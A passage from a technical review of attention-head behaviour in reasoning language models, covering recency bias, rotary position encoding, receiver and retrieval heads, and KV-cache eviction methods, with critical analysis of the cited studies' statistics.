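Yang and colleagues report that the block's length is roughly proportional to k, so its share of the top-k set stays about the same. This suggests that the heads' preference for recent text has no sharp cutoff. If the heads had a fixed span of 1,000 tokens, larger sets would fill up with older tokens.

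LessIsMore therefore reserves a fixed share of its budget for recent tokens. In a comparison of shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, 25 per cent gave the highest attention recall for most of the trace. A share of 100 per cent, which limits the model to the last 4,000 tokens, gave the lowest recall and a wrong answer. But the comparison used only the one AIME-24 problem described earlier, and the model wrote a different trace under each setting, so the recall curves come from different texts. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a mixture of recent and older tokens works better than either alone, but it provides almost no evidence that 25 per cent is better than 50.

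Older tokens clearly receive a good deal of attention. Yang and colleagues also tested StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, on an AIME problem. With 4,000 tokens kept in all, it captured less than 65 per cent of the attention, averaged from the start of the trace. The early steps raise this average, so older tokens must have received a larger share later on.

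### How position encoding gives heads a preferred distance

The preference for near or distant text comes partly from the way a model marks positions. Most recent models, including Qwen3 and Llama, use rotary position embedding. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn fast and others slowly. When a head compares a query with a key, only the difference between their positions matters. *TriAttention* writes the score of a key Δ tokens back as

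score(Δ) = Σ_f |q_f| |k_f| cos(ω_f Δ + φ_f)

Here |q_f| and |k_f| are the lengths of the arrows in pair f, ω_f is the pair's speed, and φ_f is the angle between the arrows before turning. With keys of length 128 and the usual settings, the fastest pair completes a circle in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000.

A head can be local or far-reaching depending on which pairs it uses. Take three heads whose arrows are aligned before turning, so that every φ_f is zero, and whose scores reach 6 at distance zero. The table gives the weight of a token at three distances, relative to a token at distance zero:

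| Speeds of the pairs in use (radians per token) | 30 tokens back | 300 tokens back | 1,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1 and 0.01, equally | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.97 |

The first head attends mostly to nearby tokens, the second head's weight falls slowly with distance, and the third's stays almost constant within this range. The first head's weight rises again at 1,000 tokens because the arrows have partly realigned. Nonzero angles can move the peak away from the newest token, for instance to the previous one.

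Rotary encoding therefore means that a head can favour recent text but doesn't have to. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows mathematically that when two identical keys are at different distances, the lengths and angles determine which one scores higher, and it may not be the nearer one.

The formula gives a head one fixed preference only if its queries and keys stay much the same from token to token. *TriAttention* (2026) found that they largely do before the rotation. Its measure divides the length of the average query by the average length of the queries. The result is 1 if the queries all point the same way and close to 0 if they point in all directions. In Qwen3-8B, about 90 per cent of heads scored above 0.95, and the average was nearly the same on mathematics, code and chat.

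*TriAttention* tested whether this determines where heads look by putting each head's average query and key into the formula and comparing the predicted scores with the real ones at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The correlation was 0.72 for the first head of the first layer, and the mean over heads was above 0.5 in each of three reasoning models. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation in scores and one of 0.5 for a quarter, so content still plays a large part in where heads look. If a head uses only slow pairs, distance also can't explain why it attends to a token 5,000 positions back rather than one 5,010 positions back.

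Heads that fetch information from far back do seem to rely on the slow pairs. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) explains that slow pairs would help because their contribution changes little with distance, so a relevant token still scores high from far away. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) measured how much each head's attention changed when one speed's contribution was removed. Heads with a strong tendency to retrieve depended more on low speeds, while those with a weaker tendency often depended on higher ones.

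*AdaRoPE* (2026) reports that in models trained on artificial tasks requiring attention over the last 1, 32, 128 or 512 tokens, the fast pairs contributed less as the window widened. The paper's method lets each head adjust its own position encoding. With it, one head in layer 7 kept a short reach throughout the text, while the reach of a head in layer 3 grew with position.

### Local and global heads in short solutions

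Li and colleagues looked for a link between how far back heads look and the structure of reasoning. They had formed two groups of heads, local and global, by mean backward distance, and they averaged the attention weights within each group. Their main analysis used 70 GSM8K word problems and Qwen3-4B-Base, which lacks the later training that makes Qwen3 a reasoning model. Their illustrated solution has only two short steps, so a "global" head here may look back a few hundred tokens at most.

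The local heads' average attention traces a sawtooth along the diagonal of the table of weights. Within a set phrase such as "by the way", each token attends to its immediate neighbours. At the start of a new phrase, attention reaches further back and then contracts again. Li and colleagues measure this with the windowed average attention distance, or WAAD:

WAAD(t) = Σ_i A_local[t, i] × min(t − i, 10)

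Suppose the local heads, in the middle of a phrase, give 0.8 of their weight to the previous token and 0.2 to the token four back. WAAD is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. At the start of the next phrase, suppose the weights are 0.3 at distance 1, 0.3 at distance 8 and 0.4 at distance 60. The token 60 back is counted as if it were 10 back, so that a few distant tokens don't dominate the average. WAAD therefore rises to 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.7.

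This also means that a WAAD peak shows only that attention has moved beyond the nearest words. Even the first token counts as 10 tokens back. If nothing nearby is useful at the start of a phrase and local heads put their weight on an attention sink, WAAD peaks just as it would if they had attended to an earlier result.

For the global heads, the corresponding measure is future attention influence (FAI), the average attention a token receives from later positions, here up to the end of the solution. High-FAI tokens were mostly definitions, intermediate results and decision points. Forcing the model to write a different token at these positions changed the rest of the solution more than doing so at low-FAI positions. High-FAI tokens became more frequent towards the final answer, which Li and colleagues read as the model consolidating its reasoning. The increase may be partly an effect of position,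 like the biases Bogdan and colleagues described.

Li and colleagues propose a two-beat rhythm. The model first looks back to write an introductory token (a WAAD peak), then writes an "anchor" that later tokens keep attending to (an FAI peak). They tested three links between the measures. The brackets below give the average over all tokens in the first row and the rate expected by chance in the other two:

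| Link | Mathematics | Knowledge questions | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's uncertainty about the next token at WAAD peaks (entropy) | 0.36 (0.24) | 0.71 (0.53) | 0.31 (0.24) |
| Peaks of receiver heads that are also peaks of global heads | 61% (22%) | 65% (20%) | 72% (24%) |
| FAI peaks at or just after a WAAD peak | 53% (37%) | 49% (37%) | 40% (30%) |

All three links are stronger than chance, but only the last row measures the rhythm itself, and nearly half of the anchors in mathematics do not follow it. The first link would be expected in language generally, because the start of a phrase is harder to predict than its middle. The second is the most relevant to differences between heads, because it compares global heads, which are chosen by distance, with receiver heads, which are chosen by kurtosis. However, a head can belong to both groups, so some of the agreement between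 them may come from the heads they share.

The practical test was whether these tokens help in training. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and every token in an answer gets the same credit or blame according to how that answer compares with the others. Li and colleagues multiplied the credit or blame by 1.5 for selected tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Countdown, a number puzzle, and on average over five mathematics benchmarks, with responses limited to 1,024 tokens:

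| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown, 4B model | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 37.1 | 39.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 37.1 | 39.6 |
| Most uncertain | 57.7 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Chosen by WAAD | 59.9 | 38.6 | 41.3 |
| Chosen by FAI | 60.4 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| Chosen by both | 63.1 | 39.2 | 43.2 |

The method based on both measures raised the 4B model's mathematics average from 44.8 to 47.3 with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The 8B model's average fell to 32.5 when the extra credit went to the lowest-ranked 40 per cent of tokens instead of the highest-ranked. The measures evidently identify tokens that matter for learning.

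The gains are weaker support for the proposed rhythm. They depended on taking the attention weights from the middle third of the layers, which gave the 4B model an average of 39.2. Weights from the first and last thirds gave 36.6 and 36.4, both below the 37.1 of ordinary training. If the rhythm explained the gains, we would expect them to be largest where anchors are most closely tied to WAAD peaks. That is the last third (57 per cent against 36 by chance), while the tie is weakest in the middle third (52 against 41). The gains also depended on the share of tokens. The 8B model scored 43.2 with 40 per cent, but only 40.6 with 20 per cent and 40.2 with 60 per cent, so some of the advantage may be due to tuning or chance.

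### Tokens that fade and tokens that come back

FAI averages over time, so it can't distinguish a token that many later steps use briefly from one that the model returns to after a long gap. The distinction matters for methods that save memory by deleting tokens from the KV cache, because the model can't return to a deleted token.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Long-Decoding Inference with Reasoning-Aware Attention Sparsity*, describe two kinds of older token. A milestone token receives high attention for a while, then loses it permanently. They compare it to a lemma in a proof. In one example, a model converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates attended to x = 0 and y = 3 while working out the radius and the angle. It then attended to those two results while writing the answer, and its attention to the original coordinates faded. A phoenix token goes without high attention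 for more than 128 steps and then regains it. Such tokens were almost always in the question.

They found these patterns by inspecting the attention maps of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems. Each map shows one head's weights on one problem:

| Pattern | Share of maps |
|---|---|
| Mostly the first tokens and recent text | over 70% |
| Milestone tokens | 20–25% |
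| Phoenix tokens | 1–2% |

The model has 28 layers of 28 heads, which makes 78,400 maps for 100 problems. Sorting them by eye is imprecise, and it is easy to miss a single faint lookup in a long map. The shares are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the share for phoenix tokens as a minimum.

RaaS, the method that Hu and colleagues built on these findings, keeps the whole question and deletes the generated tokens that have gone longest without ranking in the top half by attention. With 1,024 tokens in the cache, it generally matched full attention on three sets of mathematics problems. They also examined H2O, an older method that keeps the tokens with the most accumulated attention. With only 128 tokens in the cache, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began its solutions correctly, then lost track, started over repeatedly and always ran to the limit of 4,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues attribute this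 to the loss of milestone tokens, but a cache that small loses most tokens of every kind.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LazyEviction*, report that attention returns to tokens far more often. They studied two models trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output. They counted a token as active whenever its attention weight reached a threshold, and defined its recurrence interval as the longest gap between two successive active steps. Over 90 per cent of tokens had an interval above one step, and more than 80 per cent of attention maps showed recurrence. In their example from MATH500, the recurring tokens included intermediate results and conditions from the question.

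This criterion is very easy to meet. An interval above one step means only that the token fell below the threshold for at least one step and then reached it again. If a token reached the threshold at random on 90 per cent of steps, its chance of doing so on 100 steps in a row would be about 1 in 38,000. Nearly every such token would therefore count as recurring, even though its returns followed no meaningful pattern.

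The threshold is also low. For the Qwen model it was 0.0001, and that model's problems and answers on MATH500 together averaged 2,984 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over that many tokens would give each one 0.00034, so a token can count as active with less than a third of the average weight. For the Llama model on GSM8K, the threshold was 0.0005 and the average length was 344 tokens, so a token needed only about a sixth of the average weight. Even an idle head can activate tokens if, for example, it gives 0.99 of its weight to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others, because each of those then receives 0.0001, the Qwen threshold.

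Zhang and colleagues also found that 80 per cent of tokens had an interval below 175 steps for the Qwen model on MATH500. Random activity could produce similar intervals, since a token active at random on 3 per cent of steps would have a longest gap of about 170 steps over an answer of average length. The interesting tokens are among the other 20 per cent, and a demanding test would count those that regain, say, ten times the average weight after several hundred steps without it.

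The low bar explains much of the apparent conflict with Hu and colleagues, who required a visible return after more than 128 steps. It doesn't make the intervals useless for predicting which tokens a model will need. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose scores each token by

exp(−(steps since last active) / (recurrence interval)) + 1 / (recurrence interval)

A token last active 20 steps ago scores 0.83 if its longest previous gap was 100 steps, but 0.22 if it was 5, because a token that had never been inactive for more than 5 steps probably won't become active again after 20. With 192 tokens in the cache, the Llama model scored 73.6 per cent on GSM8K, against 74.7 with the full cache. Without the first term, it scored 69.7. That term also includes the time since the token was last active, so the four-point drop isn't due to the recurrence interval alone.

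### Do heads keep the same reach?

If how far back a head looks is a lasting property of that head, it is a form of specialisation in attention pattern. The results of *TriAttention* support this view, because the average queries and keys that produce a head's preferred distance hardly change with the text. *TriAttention* uses each head's average query, together with the stored keys, to decide which tokens to delete from the cache. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 42.1 per cent on AIME-24, compared with 25.4 per cent with R-KV, which relies on attention from recent queries and uses the same amount of memory. Full attention scored 57.1 per cent, so a head's average query does not fully capture which tokens matter at a given step.

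The figures reported by Hu and colleagues don't show whether particular heads specialise in milestones, because they are shares of maps, not of heads. The milestones in 20 to 25 per cent of maps could come from the same 150 to 200 of the model's 784 heads on every problem, or from most of the heads, each on a few problems. Only the first would be specialisation, and listing the heads that show milestones on each problem would distinguish the two.

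The less common attention patterns are disproportionately important. StreamingLLM keeps exactly the tokens that dominate over 70 per cent of the maps, yet Hu and colleagues found that its accuracy on reasoning problems was poor. Li and colleagues' comparison found that receiver heads and global heads share peaks, which suggests that the heads that look further back may still attend to the same tokens. If so, one shared set of tokens could serve heads that look back very different distances.

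## Do some heads have a recognisable role in reasoning?

Receiver heads, which Li and colleagues compared with their global heads, are the best-known candidates for a role in long reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues looked for them in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output. They ran it on 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and kept ten that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and the analysis covers only the part of each before the model had settled on its answer.

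The paper used the sentence scores described earlier to rank all the heads by kurtosis, averaged over the 20 traces, and mostly worked with the top 16. For example, head 6 in layer 36 has sharp peaks at a few sentences.

### A stable trait that many heads share

The same heads tend to have high kurtosis on different problems, which suggests that it is not an accident of particular texts. Bogdan and colleagues computed each head's kurtosis separately on each half of the problems, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.67. Each half has only five problems, so scores based on all ten should be more reliable. Their estimated reliability, using the Spearman–Brown formula, is 2 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67), or about 0.80.

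Some of this consistency may reflect differences between layers rather than between individual heads. Kurtosis is higher in the late layers of this model, so the halves would correlate even if the heads within each layer were interchangeable. Computing the correlation within each layer would show whether the heads themselves differ consistently.

The top 16 heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences. Within a trace, sentence scores had an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of receiver heads. For comparison, two heads that each attended equally to five sentences out of 100, and to no others, would have a correlation of 0.58 if they shared three of the five.

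This agreement supports the idea of a stable role, because the heads evidently respond to something in the trace that sets certain sentences apart. It also suggests redundancy, since a head that favours the same sentences as 15 others may be easy to replace. Bogdan and colleagues saw a clear drop in accuracy only when they disabled hundreds of heads at once. But heads that favour the same sentences can still take different information from them, like heads A and B in the earlier example.

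Randomly selected heads had a correlation of 0.45, so most of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. If each head's scores are the sum of a pattern shared by the group and a part unique to that head, the correlation equals the share of variation that comes from the shared pattern. That share would be 60 per cent for receiver heads and 45 per cent for random ones. Sentence position probably contributes to both figures, since it biases every head's scores.

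### Which sentences receiver heads favour

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types. Three types drew the most attention from receiver heads: planning ("I'll solve this by applying the area formula"), expressions of doubt, including backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake"), and checks of earlier work. Calculations drew very little, although they made up a third of all sentences.

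One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first answers 20, counting four digits for each 6. It then switches to converting the number to decimal, gets 419,430 and concludes that the answer is 19. After flagging the discrepancy, it repeats the conversion and finds that its first count included a leading zero. The sentences that receiver heads attend to most usually start one of these stages or state its result, so they divide the trace into sensible chunks.

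The model may still make substantial use of its calculations. A later step may need only one number from a calculation, and averaging scores over whole sentences can obscure that lookup. The scores are also only weakly related to how much a sentence changes the text that follows.

In a second reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, each of the same three types also drew significantly more attention than calculations and recalled facts. The differences were smaller, however, and Bogdan and colleagues used the top 64 heads for this model because that made the differences more pronounced. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) has since used receiver heads to pick out key sentences in the traces of a 7-billion-parameter model, for both mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

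### Does reasoning training create the role?

Bogdan and colleagues fed the same traces to the base version of Qwen-14B, which had not learned to reason this way, and identified its top 16 heads separately. The sentences that received the most attention got 1.8 times as much in the reasoning model as in the base model, while low-ranked sentences got less than in the base model. This suggests that training had made the heads' attention more concentrated. But the reasoning model had written the traces, so the text was unfamiliar to the base model, and that alone could have made the base model's attention more diffuse.

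The Llama pair showed no difference, and Bogdan and colleagues call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous". Since only one of the two model pairs supports it, the safest reading is that receiver heads exist before reasoning training, which may or may not strengthen them. Retrieval heads also seem to exist before reasoning training. In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, a reasoning model and its coding sibling had them in largely the same places.

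Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, argue that training adds new reasoning heads. They estimated which connections between a model's components matter most for its output, kept the strongest as a "circuit", and compared the circuits before and after training. About two thirds of the heads in the base model's circuit remained after the model was trained on a reasoning model's output, and a substantial number of new heads joined them.

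The method may partly detect conversational style, because it builds the circuits by contrasting the typical opening of a reasoning model's answer ("Okay, so I have this problem") with that of a base model ("To determine the molecular"). A head that only helps produce the chatty opening would count as a reasoning head.

### Heads that read the trace while writing the answer

After its trace, a reasoning model writes a short solution for the user. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads through which this solution draws on the trace. They studied three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, including the Llama model that Bogdan and colleagues used. In each model, they identified the ten heads that attended most to the trace while the model wrote its solution, and called them Reasoning-Focus Heads. Most were in the middle layers (8 to 16 in the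 Llama model, 14 to 22 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 12 to 20 in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model).

The total attention weight a head gives the trace is a crude criterion, because the trace is by far the longest part of the text. A head that spread its weight evenly over a 100-token question, a 3,000-token trace and a 200-token solution would give the trace 91 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found heads in the earliest layers that scored highly for this reason and whose attention had no visible structure.

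In examples plotted by Zhang and colleagues, the focus of some middle-layer heads started near the beginning of the trace and moved forward as the model wrote the solution. The path often ended near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had finished one attempt and begun to check it. Some plots had a second, parallel path through the later check, as if the head were following two versions of the solution at once.

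A head that helps to copy text would produce much the same attention pattern, because the solution largely repeats the trace in order. Zhang and colleagues found little overlap between their heads and the ten strongest induction heads, which is evidence against simple copying. But they identified induction heads using short repeated strings such as "one two three one two three", and this test could miss a head that matches a reworded step to its original.

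Head 2 in layer 16 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped to trace an algebra error. The model had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r), which gives 6r² − 4r − 24, but it dropped the constant after writing "C is 0". Averaged over all heads, attention just before this statement went mostly to nearby words. Head 2 attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is 0 and can be ignored, which suggests that the model had confused the cubic term with the constant. But the head also attended to the correct value, −24, so it would not have been possible to predict from its attention weights alone which of the two the model would use.

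### What patching the trace showed

Zhang and colleagues accept that strong attention doesn't prove dependence, so they also intervened in the models. They made pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. They then copied the residual stream at one token from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved:

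shift = (d − d_before) / (d_source − d_before)

Here d is the difference between the scores of the two candidate answers after copying, d_before is that difference before copying, and d_source is that difference in the run that supplied the copy. A shift of 0 means copying had no effect, and a shift of 1 means the preference changed completely.

Copying the token in the trace that stated the answer produced shifts of up to about 0.5. This effect faded in the middle layers, roughly where copying the last tokens before the final answer began to have an effect. Information about the answer therefore moved from the trace to the solution around these layers, which also contain most of the Reasoning-Focus Heads.

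Only attention can move information between positions, so some heads in those layers must have carried it. The experiment doesn't identify which heads, because the residual stream combines the output of every component up to that point. Copying the outputs of individual heads, both Reasoning-Focus Heads and others in the same layers, would test their role directly. The questions were also very simple, and the final statement in the trace already contained the answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model uses the earlier steps.

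### Heads that separate essential from redundant steps

*ATTNPO* applies a stricter criterion to the same stage of writing. The researchers split a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's correct traces on 300 easy questions into steps. Three other language models labelled each step as essential or redundant, and the researchers kept only unanimous labels. For each head, a step's score is the attention it receives from the solution divided by the step's length, so that long steps have no advantage. The head's accuracy is the share of essential-redundant pairs in which the essential step scores higher. Three essential and two redundant steps make six pairs, so a head that orders five correctly has an accuracy of 0.83.

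Most heads did no better than the 0.5 expected by chance. A few, which *ATTNPO* calls Key-Focus Heads, scored above 0.9, and the best reached 0.95 in this model and 0.96 in one with 7 billion parameters. These heads are mostly in the middle and late layers. Combining several heads improved the ranking only a little, so the best heads must carry largely the same signal.

The position of steps in the trace could explain part of the high accuracy. Redundant steps are often repeated checks, which come late in a trace, so a head that simply attended more to early steps would get many pairs right. Ranking the steps by position alone would give a fairer baseline than 0.5. A head that matches the solution's wording to the trace would also do well, because the solution restates the essential steps.

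The heads' scores did identify steps that mattered on harder problems. The researchers took traces that had led to correct answers on AIME-24, removed 30 per cent of the steps, and had the model write a new solution. Removing the steps that the best head scored highest made the model fail more often, even with 32 attempts per problem, while removing the lowest-scoring steps made little difference. Because the experiment removed steps rather than the head itself, the head may be very good at indicating useful steps without being the part of the model that uses them.

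The scores were also useful in training. A standard penalty on long answers cut the smaller model's average length on six mathematics benchmarks from 8,005 tokens to 4,046. Using three Key-Focus Heads to choose which steps to discourage cut the average further, to 3,114 tokens. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 61.8 per cent compared with 62.2.

### Labels from a probe

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave heads labels such as "retrieval" or "logical reasoning" using a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal vectors. They had GPT-4o break 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with one of eight functions and checked by people. As a model answered each smaller question, they recorded every head's output at up to five important words of the answer. The probe correctly identified the function from these outputs 75 to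 85 per cent of the time in six models.

Ma and colleagues then ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the probe's decision. This ranking shows which heads the probe relied on, which need not be the ones the model uses to reason. For example, a head that carries the answer "36" can help the probe detect a calculation even if that head does no arithmetic. The probe's input for each head also included the average output of its layer, so a head could score well because of other heads in the same layer.

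To test the labels, Ma and colleagues masked heads by multiplying their output by a tiny number. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed close to the original after they masked each group of heads. Retrieval here means finding information in the text, and recall means producing a fact learned in training.

| Heads masked | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
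|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Recall heads | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, the retrieval heads and the recall heads each mattered for their own function and hardly at all for the other. This is good evidence that heads specialise, and better than any of the attention statistics can provide. In Llama, masking the retrieval heads changed more recall answers than masking the recall heads did, although a second measure of similarity reversed that order.

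Labels for higher-level functions were less reliable. Masking the "logical reasoning" heads of Llama-3.1-8B left 4.7 per cent of the logic answers unchanged, compared with 54.7 per cent for random heads. In Qwen3-8B the figures were 21.9 and 20.3 per cent, so the labelled heads mattered no more than random ones. Masking the mathematics heads of Llama-3.2-3B changed fewer answers than masking random heads.

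### Do the lists name the same heads?

At least one head seems to have a recognisable role. Assuming both papers number heads from zero, the three Key-Focus Heads that *ATTNPO* used in the 1.5-billion-parameter model include head 2 of layer 16, which Zhang and colleagues used to trace the lost constant. The match is unlikely to be chance, because the model has several hundred heads, but the two criteria are closely related, since both measure attention from the solution to the trace.

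Receiver heads are harder to compare with the other heads because Bogdan and colleagues measured attention within the trace, mainly in a larger model. They also studied the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues used. In that model, receiver heads were no more common in late layers, and Reasoning-Focus Heads were mostly in layers 8 to 16, so the two sets could overlap a great deal or not at all. Calculating all three scores in one model would take little compute, since each needs only attention weights and a set of traces.

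Other lists of heads overlap to varying degrees. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), the heads associated with recognising a task from examples overlapped strongly with induction heads, while other pairs of lists overlapped much less. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) examined eight functions and found that different heads were generally important for each.

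Ma and colleagues list too many heads for them to be a small group of specialists. Their eight lists for Llama-3.1-8B range from 59 heads for calculation to 142 for logical reasoning, and they total 828 entries in a model with 1,024 heads. Either many heads appear on several lists or most of the model's heads are specialised. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that treating each head as having one function is a simplification.

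### Does a label survive a change of task?

Labels based on attention seem fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on WildBench, a set of real user requests, with the mathematics removed, eight of the top ten heads were the same. Two random lists of ten from a model with 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. Key-Focus Heads also persisted through further training. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the heads' accuracies correlated with their original values at 0.88 in the smaller model and 0.89 in the larger.

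A head with a stable attention pattern may still affect performance differently from test to test. Park and colleagues found heads that joined the circuit of a small Qwen model early in its training on word problems, and halved the output of those heads in the base model. Accuracy on AIME-24 fell from 13.3 to 3.3 per cent, but it rose from 56 to 63 per cent on MATH and from 38.5 to 42.1 per cent on AMC, another mathematics contest. The fall on AIME-24 is only three problems out of 30, but the gains on the other two tests make it hard to call these reasoning heads. The heads that emerged from imitating worked solutions also had limited overlap with those that emerged from reinforcement learning.

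Ma and colleagues tested their mathematics heads on 100 ordinary word problems. Masking these heads cut accuracy from 82 to 38 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 94 to 34 per cent in Qwen3-8B. They compared the masked models only with the intact ones, so it is unclear how much masking random heads would have reduced accuracy. They also pushed the heads' outputs in the direction typical of correct answers. In Llama this raised accuracy to 84 per cent, whether they pushed the mathematics heads or the heads for understanding meaning, so the small gain does not show which label is right.

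### Information that is present but not used

Information about a reasoning step is easy to find in a model. Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the last layer's residual stream, and it usually identified the type of sentence the model was writing. Since heads read from and write to the residual stream, a similar classifier may find such information in many heads that don't use it.

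*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by how consistently their output represented a concept across question formats, and separately by how much copying their output into another run helped the model answer correctly. The high-ranking heads in both lists were in similar layers, but the two top 20s had almost no heads in common.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, made a similar comparison for attention patterns. Their 17 models had to continue sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. In every model, some heads, which they named novelty heads, attended mostly to the symbol that occurs only once. But in Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy depended less on these heads than on randomly chosen ones. Removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, whereas removing 800 random heads typically took it below 50.

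Another group, the repetition heads, attended to the repeated symbols. Removing 130 of them lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the sequence's pattern from later heads without error. This shows that neither a striking attention pattern nor a successful classifier is enough to establish what a head contributes. The models answered without a reasoning trace, so these heads may not have the same roles in long reasoning.

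## Which heads need the whole reasoning trace?

To test directly which heads need the whole reasoning trace, researchers give some heads the full KV cache, restrict the others to the first few tokens (the attention sink) and the most recent ones, and check whether the model still reaches the right answers. This is a milder intervention than removing the restricted heads, because they can still attend to the tokens that remain. It tests only whether a head depends on the tokens between the first few and the most recent.

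Suppose that a head gives a share D of its attention to this middle text. Let o_mid be the weighted average of the value vectors there, and o_near the same average for the sink and recent tokens. With full attention, the head's result is (1 − D) o_near + D o_mid. Under restriction, the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, and the result becomes o_near. The two differ by

D (o_mid − o_near)

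A head can therefore lose access to thousands of tokens without harm if it gives them little weight, or if the average of their values is close to that of nearby text. But a small D can still matter if most of the remaining weight goes to a sink with a tiny value vector, as in the earlier example of a head that only looked idle.

### Retrieval heads and DuoAttention

The idea that only a few heads need distant text goes back to Wu, Wang and colleagues' *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). They hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model for it. A head counted as copying a token if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model was writing. The head's retrieval score was the share of the sentence it copied, so a head that copied 9 of 10 tokens scored 0.9. In four model families, only about 3 to 6 per cent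 of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. Between models that shared a base model, the heads' scores had correlations above 0.8. Disabling the highest-scoring heads damaged step-by-step reasoning as well as retrieval.

This score rewards exact copying, which is only one way to use distant text. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, instead defined retrieval heads by their effect, as heads that "significantly alter model outputs when restricted to recent tokens and attention sinks". Their method gives each head a gate α between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of its result:

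result = α × (full attention) + (1 − α) × (restricted attention)

In models with KV groups, each group has one gate, because restricting a single query head saves no memory if others in its group still need the cache. All gates start at 1, and training changes only the gates. The training texts contain ten hidden passkeys of 32 words each. Training keeps the final hidden states close to the original model's while the model recalls the passkeys, and a penalty on the sum of the gates pushes the gates towards zero.

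Llama-2-7B, which has no KV groups, could still find facts in long texts when only 25 per cent of its heads kept the full cache. A long-text version of Llama-3-8B needed the full cache for 50 per cent of its KV groups. Grouping may explain part of the difference, since a group needs the full cache if any of its four query heads does. If 25 per cent of query heads needed it and were assigned to groups at random, about 68 per cent of the groups (1 − 0.75⁴) would contain at least one such head.

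On a passkey test with Mistral-7B, the gates identified the important heads much better than attention weights did. The formula above suggests this is because attention weights measure D but not how the values differ.

### Training the gates on correct answers

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* that DuoAttention worked much worse on reasoning models than on similar models that answer without a long trace. They point out that DuoAttention chooses heads using text that is already written. A reasoning model builds on its own earlier steps, so a small error caused by a restricted head can grow over thousands of tokens.

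Their method, RLKV, uses the same kind of gate but trains it on whether the model solves problems. The reasoning version of Llama, with 8 billion parameters, has 256 gates, one for each KV group. At each training step, the model writes four answers to a problem with its current gates. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, then scores each answer against the other three:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

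If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and three of the four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. Training adjusts the gates to make answers with a positive advantage more likely, while a penalty on the average gate pushes all the gates towards zero. A gate should therefore stay high only if lowering it would make correct answers less likely. Du and colleagues call the heads with high gates reasoning-critical.

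As the gates fall, the model solves fewer problems and the rewards become less informative, but the penalty keeps lowering the gates, which can ruin the training. Du and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty by exp(r) − 1, where r is the average reward, and set it to zero when r is at or below a threshold. For the Llama model, the threshold is 0.5, and the factor is 1.01 when r is 0.7 and 1.72 when every answer is correct. They also trained only on problems that the model could already solve with full attention.

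A low gate doesn't prove that a head ignores distant text. If two heads retrieve the same earlier result, the penalty can push one gate to zero without reducing the number of correct answers, as long as the other gate stays high.

### How many heads can lose the trace?

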